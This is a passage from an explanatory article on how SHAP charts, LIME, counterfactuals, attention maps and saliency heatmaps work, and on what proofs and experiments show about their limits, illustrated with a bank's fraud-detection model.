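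Σ *π*(*S*) · [ *v*(*S*) − *φ*₀ − Σ *φᵢ* ]²

where *φ*₀ is the starting value, the inner sum covers the features in *S*, and the weight is

*π*(*S*) = (*d* − 1) / [ *C*(*d*, |*S*|) · |*S*| · (*d* − |*S*|) ]

*C*(*d*, |*S*|) is the number of combinations of that size. The weight is infinite when *S* contains no features or all of them. This forces an exact fit in both cases, so the shares add up to the difference between the model's output with all the features and its output with none. Among the other combinations, those with very few or nearly all of the features have the largest weights. With four features, a single feature or a set of three has a weight of 0.25, and a pair has 0.125.

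Lundberg and Lee proved that the regression returns the exact Shapley values if it covers every combination. For the frozen account, the new recipient alone would get a share of 0.20 and the device alone 0.10, but the two shares have to total 0.70. The best fit adds 0.20 to each, which gives the same Shapley values as before, 0.40 and 0.30. If the regression covers only a sample of combinations, the result is approximate, so two runs on the same account can produce slightly different bars.

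TreeSHAP avoids sampling, but it works only for models built from decision trees. A decision tree is a series of tests, such as "is the recipient new?", and each path ends in a number. Many fraud models add up the numbers from hundreds of trees. Because of additivity, TreeSHAP can work out the shares in each tree separately and then add them. Within a tree, it doesn't need to run every combination, because many end at the same number. It goes down the branches once, counting the combinations that would reach each end. Lundberg and colleagues calculated that sampling methods would have needed almost two days of processor time to explain their kidney-disease data, and more than three years for the interaction values. TreeSHAP gives the same answer every time, but that answer is exact only for the chosen version of absence.

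A third approach is to train a neural network to predict the shares. During training, the software samples a few combinations for each account and penalises the network for the same squared error that KernelSHAP minimises, so nobody has to compute the correct shares beforehand. Once trained, the network explains a new account in milliseconds, fast enough for card payments. Oliveira e Silva and colleagues compared such networks with long KernelSHAP runs and considered the match close, although the two agreed on the most important feature only 80 per cent of the time on average for the marginal version and 63 per cent for the conditional version. A reviewer who looks only at the longest bar would therefore quite often see the wrong feature.

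### How to read the chart

SHAP charts start from a base value, usually the average score, and end at the score of the account under review. A waterfall chart puts each feature on its own row, with a bar that begins where the previous one ended. For the account that scored 0.93, the chart might contain these figures.

| Feature | Bar | Running total |
| --- | --- | --- |
| (Average score) | | 0.10 |
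| First payment to an overseas payee | +0.50 | 0.60 |
| Login at night | +0.25 | 0.85 |
| Large amount | +0.14 | 0.99 |
| Customer for ten years | −0.06 | 0.93 |

A force chart lays the same bars end to end along one line. The bars that raise the score extend from the left, those that lower it extend from the right, and the two groups meet at the model's score, 0.93.

The reviewer can correctly conclude that this account scored 0.83 above average and that the overseas payment accounts for 0.50 of that, more than everything else combined. The payment is therefore the first thing to check, for example against the customer's note about a house purchase. The small negative bar shows that ten years of ordinary banking lowered the score only slightly.

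Each bar shows how much one input moved the model's score, not whether the payment was fraudulent. It also doesn't show what the score would be if that input were different. In the two-input freeze, subtracting the device's bar from 0.80 gives 0.50, but the model's score for a familiar device is 0.30.

Reviewers also need to check the units. Many charts for yes-or-no predictions use log-odds, the logarithm of the ratio between the chance that something is true and the chance that it isn't. On that scale, a bar of length 1 raises a score from 0.10 to 0.23, but from 0.93 only to 0.97. Charts may also leave features out. The reviewers in Oliveira e Silva and colleagues' study saw only the four largest bars, and with 54 features, the other 50 can have a large combined effect. Automatic phrases next to the bars, such as "Age value of 70 is high", repeated the value without explaining why the model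 treated it as risky.

### LIME and counterfactual explanations

LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations) also produces one number per feature. It makes many altered copies of the case, runs the model on them, and fits a simple linear formula to the results, giving more weight to copies closer to the original. A penalty can keep the formula short. Lundberg and Lee showed that LIME has the same additive form as SHAP, but that its designers chose the weights by rule of thumb, so the numbers need not be Shapley values or add up to the score. The numbers also change with the weights. If LIME gives the frozen account a weight of 1, the two copies with one change ½ each, and the copy with both changes ¼, then without a penalty it attributes 0.47 to the recipient and 0.37 to the device, and its formula gives a score of 0.76 instead of 0.80.

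A counterfactual explanation describes a small change that would have led to a different decision, rather than dividing up the score. For example, it might say "with a familiar device, the score would have been 0.30 and the bank would not have frozen the account". The reviewer can act on that by checking whether the customer has just bought a new phone. There may be several such changes (a familiar recipient would also have prevented this freeze), so the software has to pick which to show. It needs a measure of how small a change is, and rules to exclude impossible changes such as a customer getting younger. Oliveira e Silva and colleagues warn that the result can be sensitive to these choices.

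### Using SHAP to check the model itself

SHAP is more reliable when developers use it to look for faults in a model, because they can combine thousands of explanations and then test what they find. One such fault is a data leak, where the training data contain information that the model won't have when it makes real decisions. Suppose the bank's table includes the number of calls to its fraud helpline, and customers mostly call after they discover a theft. The model would do very well on old cases and badly on new ones. If a developer averaged the lengths of the bars over 10,000 old accounts, the helpline field would probably rank near the top. The developer could then remove the field, retrain the model and measure how much accuracy it loses.

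Averages can hide rare effects. A field that adds 0.60 to the score of one account in 1,000, and nothing to the rest, has an average effect of 0.0006. Lundberg and colleagues therefore plot a dot for every case. In a model of mortality based on 14,407 people, the plot showed medical measurements that mattered little on average but greatly raised the predicted risk for a few people. An auditor who sees such a plot before the bank starts using its model can examine the unusual accounts and judge whether they should be scored differently.

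Lundberg and colleagues also applied SHAP to a model's errors, using hospital records of 147,000 procedures. They trained a model on the first year of data to predict how long each procedure would take, and treated the next three years as a simulated deployment. They then divided the model's error, instead of its prediction, among the features, so a positive share meant that a feature was making the predictions worse. As a test, they swapped the labels of operating rooms 6 and 13 partway through the deployment. The swap was not visible in the model's overall error, but the chart of room 6's share of the error changed sharply when it happened.

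The same method found two problems that the researchers had not planted. A temporary fault in the hospital's record system had corrupted the field for general anaesthesia. A field for atrial fibrillation (an irregular heartbeat) had gradually gone from helping the predictions to harming them, as new technology and staffing changed how long one heart procedure took. These findings are better evidence for the method than the swapped rooms, where the researchers knew what to look for, but all the tests used old records rather than a live system.

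In each of these cases, a long bar gives the developer something to investigate. A short bar is much weaker evidence that the model ignores an input, because an input that raises the score in some combinations and lowers it in others can have an average effect of zero.

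## What proofs and tests show about the limits of SHAP

In the bank's two-input freeze, SHAP gave the new recipient a share of 0.40. With a familiar recipient, the model's score would have dropped by 0.60, from 0.80 to 0.20. A reader could easily mistake the SHAP share for the effect of this change and expect a score of 0.40.

### A share is not an effect

The 0.40 is the average of the recipient's contributions in the two possible orders, 0.20 and 0.60. A reviewer who asks what a familiar recipient would have changed needs only the 0.60, because this customer's device was unfamiliar. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* points out that the effect of changing one input is only one of the contributions in the average.

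An input's share matches its effect when the model adds up a separate amount for each input. Each input then contributes the same amount in every order, and its share is the effect of moving it from its average value to its actual one. The freeze model doesn't add separate amounts in this way, because much of its score comes from the combination of the two warning signs.

Even the sign of a share can mislead. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations* gives the example of a model with one input, *x*, and the output 2 − (*x* − 1)². If *x* follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, the average output is 0. A person with *x* = 1 gets an output of 2, so *x* has a share of +2. That positive share might lead someone who wants a higher output to raise *x*, but 2 is the maximum, so any change to *x* lowers the output.

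Two inputs can have equal SHAP values even when changing one would affect the output much more than changing the other. Suppose a model multiplies two independent inputs that each average zero. If the inputs are 10 and 0.1, the output is 1 and SHAP gives each input 0.5. Adding 1 to the smaller input would raise the output to 11, while adding 1 to the larger would raise it only to 1.1.

### Credit for a copied field

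The model that detects overseas payments and ignores their currency is an example of a copied field, because the currency (*x*₂) always matches the destination (*x*₁). The average output is 0.5 and an overseas payment scores 1, so SHAP divides the difference of 0.5 between the two fields. The table shows how each version of SHAP calculates the shares.

| | Marginal version | Conditional version |
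| --- | --- | --- |
| *x*₁ first | *x*₁ adds 0.5, *x*₂ adds 0 | *x*₁ adds 0.5, *x*₂ adds 0 |
| *x*₂ first | *x*₂ adds 0, *x*₁ adds 0.5 | *x*₂ adds 0.5, *x*₁ adds 0 |
| Share of *x*₁ | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Share of *x*₂ | 0 | 0.25 |

The versions differ only when *x*₂ comes first, because only the conditional version uses *x*₂ to infer *x*₁.

This is consistent with the dummy axiom, which gives zero to a feature that never adds anything. Janzing and colleagues explain that the axiom applies to the payoff *v*, not to the model. Learning *x*₂ changes the conditional *v* from 0.5 to 1, so *x*₂ is not a dummy in that game even though the model ignores it.

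In the conditional version, copies can also change the other bars. In the earlier example with 100 typical payments, the recipient had a share of 0.325 and the device 0.275. If the bank adds a second field that repeats the device information, without changing the model's scores, the recipient's share becomes about 0.317 and each device field gets about 0.142. A reviewer would then think the recipient more than twice as important as either device field. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations* warns that two fairness audits of effectively the same model could differ in this way just because one auditor counted a redundant field and the other didn't.

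Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, found something similar in health records from 25,535 people. They trained a linear model to predict death within five years from age, income, blood pressure and waist circumference. When they included body mass index in the explanation, the conditional version of SHAP attributed part of the prediction to it, even though the model did not use it, and the other features looked less important.

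### Which version is right

Janzing and colleagues argue for the marginal version by treating a model's inputs as causes of its output. They distinguish a fact about the world from the value typed into the software. A tester can change the typed currency without sending any money, so nobody has to work out how facts such as currency and destination cause each other.

*Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations* calls the choice between the conditional and marginal versions a "catch-22", because the conditional version requires estimating how the features depend on each other, while the shares in the marginal version depend partly on how the model responds to impossible accounts.

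Chen and colleagues reply that each version suits a different question. If an applicant wants to know why a bank's model refused her a loan, the explanation should be true to the model, which favours the marginal version. A biologist who uses a model to find out which genes matter cares about the data rather than the model itself, so it helps to spread credit across correlated genes.

They tested both cases. Using data from the lending site LendingClub, they ranked each applicant's features by share and reset up to ten of them, one at a time, to their average values. The predicted risk of default fell much faster with the marginal ranking. For the biological case, they used measurements of 1,000 genes from leukaemia patients and simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of the genes. The conditional ranking recovered more of those 40 genes.

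The loan test is weaker evidence than it looks because it used a model that is linear in the log-odds. For such a model, the marginal share is exactly the change from resetting a feature to its average, so the marginal ranking was almost certain to do better. Chen and colleagues' distinction still seems right, and it supports giving bank reviewers the marginal version despite the impossible accounts.

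### A theorem about reading the model from the chart

In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) asked what anyone can work out about a model from shares alone, such as whether a slightly larger payment would have raised or lowered the score. Their theorem concerns attribution methods that are complete, meaning they satisfy the efficiency axiom, and linear. Linear means that if a model adds up separate functions of its inputs, each input gets the share it would get from its own function. They count SHAP among these methods, along with Integrated Gradients, which adds up the model's sensitivity to each input along a path from the baseline to the case.

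The theorem further assumes that the input can vary continuously around its current value and that the baseline includes some values outside the range the reviewer is asking about. It also assumes that the models considered are flexible enough to combine any behaviour inside that range with straight-line behaviour outside it. Reasonably large neural networks are.

Under these assumptions, no rule for interpreting the shares is reliably better than guessing. Let sensitivity be the lowest chance, across all the models in which the score falls, that the rule correctly answers "falls". Let specificity be the same for "rises". Then

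specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

A coin toss gets 0.5 on both, which already reaches this limit.

An example shows why. Two models score an account only by the size of a payment, and the baseline payment is £100.

| Payment | Score from model A | Score from model B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| £100 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| £450 | 0.55 | 0.65 |
| £500 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| £550 | 0.65 | 0.55 |

For a payment of £500, both models score 0.60, which is 0.50 above the baseline. The shares must add up to that difference, and the payment is the only input, so its share is 0.50 in both models. But a slightly larger payment raises the score in model A and lowers it in model B. A reviewer who sees only the share has to treat the two models alike. If the reviewer answers "rises" with probability *τ*, they are right about A with probability *τ* and about B with probability 1 − *τ*.

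The same share can also change when the model's behaviour near the case does not. If developers altered model A to score £100 payments at 0.30, the share at £500 would fall from 0.50 to 0.30, although the model would behave as before around £500. In their proof, Bilodeau and colleagues take any behaviour near the case and any share, and construct a model that has both by adjusting its output elsewhere in the baseline.

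The theorem means that a share close to zero doesn't, on its own, show that a feature has no effect. Bilodeau and colleagues cite an analysis of cancer trials in which researchers took such shares as a sign that an eligibility rule had no effect on the survival result.

### How much the theorem rules out

"No better than guessing" describes the worst case. A rule fails the theorem's standard if it goes wrong on even one model that the assumptions allow, so the theorem doesn't show that reviewers at a particular bank would do as badly as a coin toss. It also doesn't apply when the bank knows that its model is linear. Many fraud models use decision trees, which don't strictly fit the theorem because their outputs change in steps instead of slopes, but the payment example also works with steps. The conditional version of SHAP isn't linear when features are correlated, as the copied field shows.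 It still has the same limitation, because both versions give the same shares when there is only one input.

Bilodeau and colleagues also looked at less extreme cases, using a family of simple curves with one input. On average over randomly chosen curves, the sign of the share was wrong about the model's direction between 25 and 50 per cent of the time.

They also ran tests on eight standard datasets, five of tables and three of images. For each dataset, they trained ten neural networks and picked 20 cases. They then moved one feature at a time by up to 10 per cent of its range and recorded whether the output rose or fell, and whether it was unusually sensitive to that feature. SHAP and Integrated Gradients came close to random guessing in almost every test. Simpler methods that use only the model's behaviour near the case, including LIME, sometimes did much better on tables, though not on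 images. These tests are more relevant to a bank than the worst case is, but most of the tables had only about ten features, and none of the models was a set of decision trees.

A more direct method remains possible, which is to run the model again with different inputs. Bilodeau and colleagues worked out how many runs it takes to tell whether a model is sensitive to a feature. If *n* is the number of runs, *ε* the smallest change in output worth detecting, *δ* the distance the feature may move and *L* the fastest rate at which the output can change, the chance of detecting sensitivity is

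1 − (1 − 2*ε*/(*Lδ*))ⁿ

With *ε* = 0.01, *δ* = 0.05 and *L* = 1, five runs detect it 92 per cent of the time, and the test never gives a false alarm. The number of runs needed grows steeply if several features can change together. For ten features, Bilodeau and colleagues estimate that a detection rate above 90 per cent takes roughly 20,000 runs. But a reviewer who wants to know what a familiar device would have changed needs only one run.

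*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves that separate scores for each feature can fail even for very simple functions with a single group of correlated features. This is a more pessimistic result than that of Bilodeau and colleagues, whose proof requires models that can represent complicated functions. *Sum-of-Parts* also proves a positive result for scores given to whole groups of features. At the bank, that would mean showing one bar for everything about the device instead of one for each device field.

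### When an irrelevant feature gets more credit

Huang and Marques-Silva (2023), in *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability*, judge explanations by logic instead of averages. They look for sets of features that, when held at their current values, guarantee the model's result whatever values the other features take. Such a set is an explanation if no feature can be dropped from it without losing the guarantee. A feature is relevant if it belongs to at least one explanation and irrelevant otherwise.

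In one example, a model has three inputs that are each 0 or 1. It outputs 1 if *x*₁ and *x*₂ are both 1, or if *x*₁ is 0 and *x*₃ is 1. For the case (1, 0, 1), *x*₁ and *x*₂ guarantee an output of 0, so *x*₃ is irrelevant in this case. But if all eight input combinations are equally common, *x*₃ still gets a Shapley value of 0.125.

This is harder to tolerate because relevant features don't always get more than irrelevant ones. The table below adapts an example from *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva, 2026). Suppose the four kinds of account are equally common.

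| Account | Device | Score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Company | Familiar | 0.80 |
| Company | Unfamiliar | 0.80 |
| Personal | Familiar | 0.20 |
| Personal | Unfamiliar | 1.00 |

A company's account with an unfamiliar device scores 0.80. The account type alone guarantees that score, whatever the device, but SHAP assigns 0 to the account type and 0.10 to the device.

The average score is 0.70. If the account type is added first, it raises the expected score to 0.80, a contribution of +0.10. If the device is added first, it raises the expected score to 0.90, and the account type then lowers it to 0.80, a contribution of −0.10. The account type's two contributions average to zero, so its SHAP value is zero. Because account type and device are independent here, the marginal and conditional versions of SHAP give the same values, and settling the dispute between them wouldn't change this result.

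*A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) proves that Shapley values can rank irrelevant features above relevant ones in yes-or-no functions with arbitrarily many inputs. It leaves for later research how such functions are distributed, which matters to a bank that wants to know whether its own model is one of them. *The Explanation Game* (2025), from the same line of research, says these results call into question the conclusions of thousands of papers that build on SHAP. That goes too far, because an example of SHAP misleading doesn't show that it misled in any particular paper.

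Whether a feature counts as relevant also depends on the question. If the bank freezes any account that scores above 0.70, an unfamiliar device guarantees a freeze, because both accounts with an unfamiliar device score at least 0.80. The device is therefore relevant to the freeze, even though it is irrelevant to the score. The account type is relevant to both, so its share of 0 is misleading in both cases.

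### Corrected scores

*Towards trustable SHAP scores* (Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva, 2024) attributes these results to SHAP's payoff *v*, an expected output, rather than to Shapley's rule. The paper keeps the rule and proposes new payoffs that respect the logical definition of relevance.

A simple payoff of this kind gives a set of features 1 if the set guarantees the result and 0 if it doesn't. For the company account, the account type alone gets 1, the device alone gets 0, and both together get 1. Shapley's rule gives the account type the whole 1 and the device 0, as you would expect from the table of scores.

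The correction has drawbacks. A payoff of 1 or 0 doesn't show how far a feature moved the score, so it can't distinguish a strong warning sign from a weak one if both are necessary for the result. Software also has to rule out every exception to establish a guarantee, which can be very hard for a complex model. Huang and Marques-Silva argued that there is unlikely to be a fast general algorithm for computing scores that respect relevance, even for some fairly restricted kinds of model. Létoffé and colleagues have since identified families of models for which these scores can feasibly be computed. They also suggest a small change to the existing SHAP software that removes some of the faults with almost no loss of speed.

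*The Explanation Game* claims that its redefinition overcomes all the previously reported limitations. But the paper judges success mostly by the group's own definition of relevance. A bank would still need to find out whether the new scores help anyone catch a wrong freeze.

### Disagreement and instability

Two explanation methods could give a reviewer different results for the company account. SHAP points to the device. Changing one input at a time and rerunning the model points to the account type. A personal account with the same device would score 1.00, while a company account with a familiar device would still score 0.80. Researchers call this the disagreement problem. The methods measure different things, but software often presents their results in similar bar charts.

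Different versions of SHAP can also rank features differently. Oliveira e Silva and colleagues compared eight Shapley formulations on several sets of risk data and found that none was best on every measure. One measure was a deletion test, which removes features in order of importance and checks how quickly the model becomes uncertain. A baseline of zeros had the best (lowest) score, 0.11, and a baseline of averages scored 0.19, but results varied between datasets and models and the ranges overlapped. The zero baseline's rankings had little in common with those of versions that draw substitutes from real data. A deletion test also has to replace each removed feature with something, so it may favour a version that uses similar substitutes.

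The same comparison measured how much the shares change when the inputs change slightly. Versions that concentrated the credit on a few features tended to be less stable than those that spread it more widely. A bank that wants short charts may therefore have to accept different charts for two nearly identical accounts. Some instability is legitimate, because the explanation should change when a tiny change in a payment makes the score jump. Oliveira e Silva and colleagues therefore divided the change in the shares by the change in the score.

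Sampling also causes variation. If software estimated the shares in the two-input freeze from ten randomly drawn orders, it would wrongly rank the device first about 17 per cent of the time. With 100 orders, it would do so less than 1 per cent of the time.

Huang and Marques-Silva compared the output of the SHAP software with exact Shapley values, using models whose structure makes exact calculation possible. The two methods almost never ranked the features in the same order. The differences may be small, since swapping two minor features is enough to make the rankings differ. Still, the result suggests that reviewers shouldn't read much into the order of bars with similar lengths in a SHAP chart.

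### Wrong method or wrong question?

Defenders of SHAP can answer many of these criticisms by saying that a feature's share is meant to explain why a particular score differs from the baseline, not to predict what would happen if an input changed.

In reply to Sundararajan and Najmi, Janzing and colleagues make a good case that SHAP measures how much each input explains a score's difference from the average. For example, a model might add two independent warning signs, each worth 1 point, where one appears in 90 per cent of accounts and the other in 10 per cent. For an account with both, SHAP gives the common sign 0.1 and the rare sign 0.9. Sundararajan and Najmi objected that inputs the model treats identically should get equal shares. Janzing and colleagues answer that the rare sign does more to explain why this account is above average. SHAP does not measure the effect of removing a sign,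 which would lower the score by exactly 1 point in either case.

A different baseline can also help. For the company account, SHAP compares the score of 0.80 with an average of 0.70, which no account in the example gets. A reviewer might learn more from a comparison with a personal account that has a familiar device and scores 0.20. With that baseline, SHAP attributes 0.20 of the difference to the account type and 0.40 to the device. The account type no longer disappears from the explanation, though the device still gets more credit.

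So the defence works for only some of the failures. It fully resolves the complaint about the two warning signs. It also explains how a feature that settles the score can get a share of 0, but a reviewer who sees that chart will still look in the wrong place. Much depends on whether the people who use the charts know what the charts measure. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations* cites a study in which many data scientists misunderstood what SHAP showed but still used it to judge whether a model was ready for use. Bank reviewers, who generally have less training in statistics, are unlikely to do better without help.

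The owner of a harmful model can also make its attributions look harmless, and no choice of question solves this problem.

### What a reviewer can ask a SHAP chart

| Question | Can the chart answer it? | Where else to look |
| --- | --- | --- |
| How far is this score from the baseline? | Yes, if the chart states the baseline | |
| Which inputs got most of that difference? | Yes, apart from sampling error and hidden bars | |
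| What might be worth checking first? | It can suggest a place to start | The customer's file |
| What would the score be with a familiar device? | No | Run the model again with that change |
| Does the model ignore this field? | No, a zero can hide effects that cancel out | Change the field in many different cases |
| Is the account really in a thief's hands? | No | Phone the customer |

A reviewer can't answer the last question from the chart, because the shares add up to the model's score whether or not the score is right. Suppose two accounts send the same payment to a new overseas payee, with all other inputs identical. One account's owner is buying a house, and a thief has taken over the other account. The model gives both payments the same score, and SHAP gives both the same chart.

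Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025), in *Explanations are a Means to an End*, prove a more general version of this point. They imagine an ideal decision-maker who has the inputs and the model's prediction and knows how these relate to the truth. SHAP computes its chart from the same inputs and prediction, so the chart adds no evidence about the truth and can't improve the ideal decision-maker's decisions.

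A real reviewer with two minutes and 54 fields can't take everything in, so a chart may help by directing attention to the overseas payment. Even then, most of the useful information is in the case itself. Guo and colleagues applied their framework to a model that reads chest X-rays and estimated how much each type of explanation, on its own, could help a doctor decide on treatment. They found that SHAP and LIME could help less than a similar earlier case, and that every explanation they tried could help much less than the full information about the patient.

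## What attention maps and heatmaps show

A SHAP chart with one bar per input suits a fraud model with a few dozen named fields. A customer's note may have hundreds of words and an X-ray has millions of pixels, so software usually colours the words or pixels instead. An attention map bases the colours on the weights that a network's attention layers use to combine parts of the input, while a saliency map uses scores from an attribution method. Reviewers tend to read both as showing what the model based its answer on, but the calculations often don't support that conclusion.

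### How an attention layer mixes words

Suppose a language model reads a customer's note that begins "We bought a house". The model represents each word as a list of numbers called a vector. Real models split text into tokens, which can be words or parts of words. An attention layer uses each word's vector to compute three more, called the query, the key and the value. Queries and keys determine how much weight each word gets, and values hold the information that the layer passes on.

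To update its vector for "house", the layer compares the query for "house" with the key of every word so far. If the query is (2, 0, 1, 1) and the key for "bought" is (1, 3, 1, 1), it multiplies the matching numbers and adds them up, which gives 2 + 0 + 1 + 1 = 4. It then divides by the square root of the vectors' length, here √4 = 2, so "bought" gets a score of 2. A function called softmax turns the scores into positive weights that add up to 1:

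*αⱼ* = exp(*q*·*kⱼ*/√*d*) / Σ exp(*q*·*kₙ*/√*d*)

Here *q* is the query, *kⱼ* is the key of word *j*, *d* is the vectors' length, and the sum runs over all the words so far. Finally, the layer multiplies each value vector by its weight and adds up the results.

| Word | Score | Weight | Value vector | Weight × value |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| We | 3 | 0.64 | (−0.2, 0) | (−0.13, 0) |
| bought | 2 | 0.24 | (2, 1) | (0.47, 0.24) |
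| a | 0 | 0.03 | (1, 0) | (0.03, 0) |
| house | 1 | 0.09 | (1, 2) | (0.09, 0.17) |

The output is (0.46, 0.41). An attention map would colour "We" most strongly, but most of the output comes from "bought".

### Why a large weight can have a small effect

"We" has little effect here because its value vector is small. *Attention is Not Only a Weight* (2020) therefore proposed multiplying each weight by the size of the vector it applies to. Cunningham and Muça Cirone (2026), in *Contribution Weights*, also take direction into account, since a vector that points away from the output reduces it. Their measure is

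contribution = *α* × (size of value vector ÷ size of output) × cos(angle between them)

By this measure, "bought" contributes 83 per cent of the output, "house" 29 per cent, "a" 4 per cent and "We" −16 per cent.

The first word in the example behaves much like the first token in real language models, which often gets a large share of the attention regardless of which token it is. Mudarisov, Burtsev and colleagues (2026) examined five models in *Geometric Analysis of Token Selection in Multi-Head Attention* and found that this token's value vector was typically 3 to 10 times smaller than the others and tended to point slightly away from them.

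Cunningham and Muça Cirone found that attention weights alone explained about 5 per cent of the variation in tokens' contributions in one model, Llama-3.1-8B, or 45 per cent if they left out the first token. Those figures depend on their own definition of a contribution. A better test is to delete the tokens that a measure ranks highest and check how much worse the model becomes at predicting text. When they ran this test on four models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, raw attention weights were the worst of four measures at finding the tokens that mattered.

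Removing the first token from the map doesn't fix the problem. When Cunningham and Muça Cirone shrank the token's value vector towards zero, the model's predictions got worse, apparently because the token helps cancel many small, irrelevant contributions.

Attention maps are also harder to interpret in later layers. After the first layer, the vector for "house" already contains information about "bought". If a later layer gives "house" a large weight, the map highlights that word, even though the useful information may be that the customer bought something. After dozens of layers, a word's position is a poor guide to what its vector contains.

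Each layer also runs many attention calculations in parallel. These are called heads, and each has its own queries, keys and values. *Real-Time Visual Attribution Streaming in Thinking Model* (2026) gives the example of a model with 32 layers of 36 heads each, which produces 1,152 attention values for every pairing of a text passage with an image region. A single heatmap can show only one of these values for each pairing, or an average of them.

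### The dispute over attention as explanation

The best-known debate about attention maps took place in 2019, before today's large language models existed. It concerned BiLSTMs, networks that read a text word by word in both directions. The ones studied had a single attention layer near the end.

Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, assumed that if attention weights faithfully explain a prediction, they should roughly agree with other measures of a word's importance, and different weights should lead to a different prediction.

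Jain and Wallace compared attention with gradients, which measure how sensitive the prediction is to each word, and with the effect of leaving each word out. For a BiLSTM network on film reviews, the average rank correlation was 0.37 with gradients and about 0.3 with leaving words out, where 1 would be perfect agreement. In a simpler network that processed each word separately, the correlation with gradients was about 0.65. Jain and Wallace suspected that the correlation was lower for the BiLSTM because it mixes information from the whole text into each word's vector before it computes attention.

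They then kept the rest of the model fixed and looked for very different attention weights that barely changed the prediction. In one negative review, they could move the attention from "waste" to "was" without changing the score of 0.01. They argued that "waste" and "was" can't both be responsible for the prediction. One exception was a model that detected diabetes from hospital notes. When it predicted the disease, moving the attention did change the prediction, probably because a few words determined the result.

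Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accepted the correlation results but objected to the replacement weights. A model learns to compute its attention weights along with everything else it learns, but Jain and Wallace had inserted new weights separately for each text, and no trained model had produced those weights.

Wiegreffe and Pinter first checked whether the models needed attention. On one set of news articles, giving every word the same weight lowered the F1 score (an accuracy measure with a maximum of 1) only from 0.964 to 0.960. They dropped that dataset because changing the weights could hardly have mattered there. They also retrained the model from different random starting points to see how much attention varies from that alone.

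Next, they trained whole models to copy the original's predictions while using different attention weights. The models managed this, but their weights differed less from the original's than Jain and Wallace's had. They then gave both sets of weights to a simple network that saw each word without its neighbours. On film reviews, the network scored 0.905 with the original weights, 0.863 with equal weights and 0.700 with the alternative weights, so the original weights had captured something about which words matter. On one of the four datasets, which concerned types of anaemia, the alternative weights did just as well as the original ones.

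Much of the disagreement was about what counts as an explanation. Jain and Wallace wanted to know which words were responsible for a prediction, so finding a second, equally good map cast doubt on the first. Wiegreffe and Pinter thought attention could provide one explanation among several, and that an explanation meant only to be plausible doesn't have to be unique. They agreed that their results should worry anyone looking for a single faithful explanation. A bank reviewer has more reason to use Jain and Wallace's standard, because a plausible map that doesn't reflect how the model reached its decision can make a wrong freeze look justified.

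### What later work finds in language models

Results from a BiLSTM with one attention layer may not hold for models with a thousand attention heads. In a related test on small language models, Dangal and Shakya (2026), in *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention*, increased the attention on punctuation and words such as "the" and "of" by 16 to 24 per cent. This made no clear difference in two models, may have harmed a third, and had mixed effects in a fourth that roughly cancelled out. The largest model had only about 3 billion parameters, and they confirmed the increase only over short distances in the text, so this is weak evidence about the models companies now use.

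Attention weights can still be useful if researchers calibrate them. *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (2025) describes a method that deletes random parts of a text, measures how the model's output changes, and learns how much weight to give each attention head. It can then explain new outputs from their attention weights alone. These explanations were about as reliable as those from running deletion tests on every output, and took several times less computation. Averaging the heads instead of learning their weights could be quite inaccurate.

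*The elephant in the interpretability room* (2020) asks why anyone who wants to know which words mattered would use attention instead of a saliency method designed for that purpose. One reason is that the model has already computed the attention weights. But a bank would need to know whether its software had calibrated those weights against the effect of deleting words or just averaged them.

Even a calibrated attention map doesn't show why the model attended from one word to another. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) describes a method developed at Anthropic to explain attention patterns. The method looks for the features (patterns of activity inside the model) whose interactions produced the attention between two words.

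*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) proposes a stricter definition of faithfulness with two conditions. The scores must predict the effect of changing the input or the model's internal state, and training must have prepared the model for such changes. The second condition resembles Wiegreffe and Pinter's objection to weights that no trained model had produced. It would also rule out testing a fraud model on impossible accounts absent from its training data.

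A developer can use an attention map that falls short of this standard to look for faults, as *A General Survey on Attention Mechanisms in Deep Learning* (2022) suggests. If the map highlights the bank's standard email footer, the developer can delete the footer and see whether the score changes.

### How software draws a heatmap on an image

The simplest saliency map for an image uses gradients. For each pixel, software calculates how fast the model's score would change if the pixel became slightly brighter or darker, and colours the pixel accordingly. This method can miss important evidence. If a large tumour has already pushed the score close to its maximum, a small change to any one pixel hardly changes the score, so the tumour may look unimportant.

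Grad-CAM works with larger regions. Many image models are convolutional networks, which slide small pattern detectors across the image. Each detector produces a grid that records where its pattern appears. Grad-CAM takes the grids from the last convolutional layer and uses gradients to work out how strongly each one affects the score. It then adds the grids together with those strengths as weights, and sets negative totals to zero:

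heat at a location = max(0, Σ *wₖAₖ*)

Here *Aₖ* is the value of grid *k* at that location and *wₖ* is the grid's weight. The last grids may have only 7 by 7 cells, so the software stretches the result to cover the image. This stretching makes Grad-CAM maps look like soft blobs.

### Sanity checks

A map can outline the right object, and so look convincing, even when it reveals nothing about what the model has learned, as Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues showed in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018). They replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, layer by layer, starting at the output. This destroys what the network has learned, so a map that explains what it learned should change.

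Simple gradient maps and Grad-CAM maps changed when the network's layers were randomized. Maps from Guided Backpropagation, a gradient variant that discards negative gradients on the way back through the network, barely changed, whether the method was used alone or combined with Grad-CAM. With Integrated Gradients, the outline of a bird was still visible after several blocks of layers had been randomized, but the map no longer matched the original in which pixels counted for the prediction and which counted against it.

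In a second test, Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the labels in the training data. The networks memorised the wrong labels but did no better than chance on new images. On a handwritten zero, the Guided Backpropagation map still marked most of the digit as positive evidence. Maps from the failing methods also looked much like the output of an edge detector, a program that traces outlines without any training.

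These tests are useful mainly for rejecting methods, because a map that changes with the network's weights may still misrepresent how the network uses the image. Researchers still apply them to newer designs. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025), for example, reports that its maps changed greatly when its network's weights were randomized.

### Where the model looked, and why

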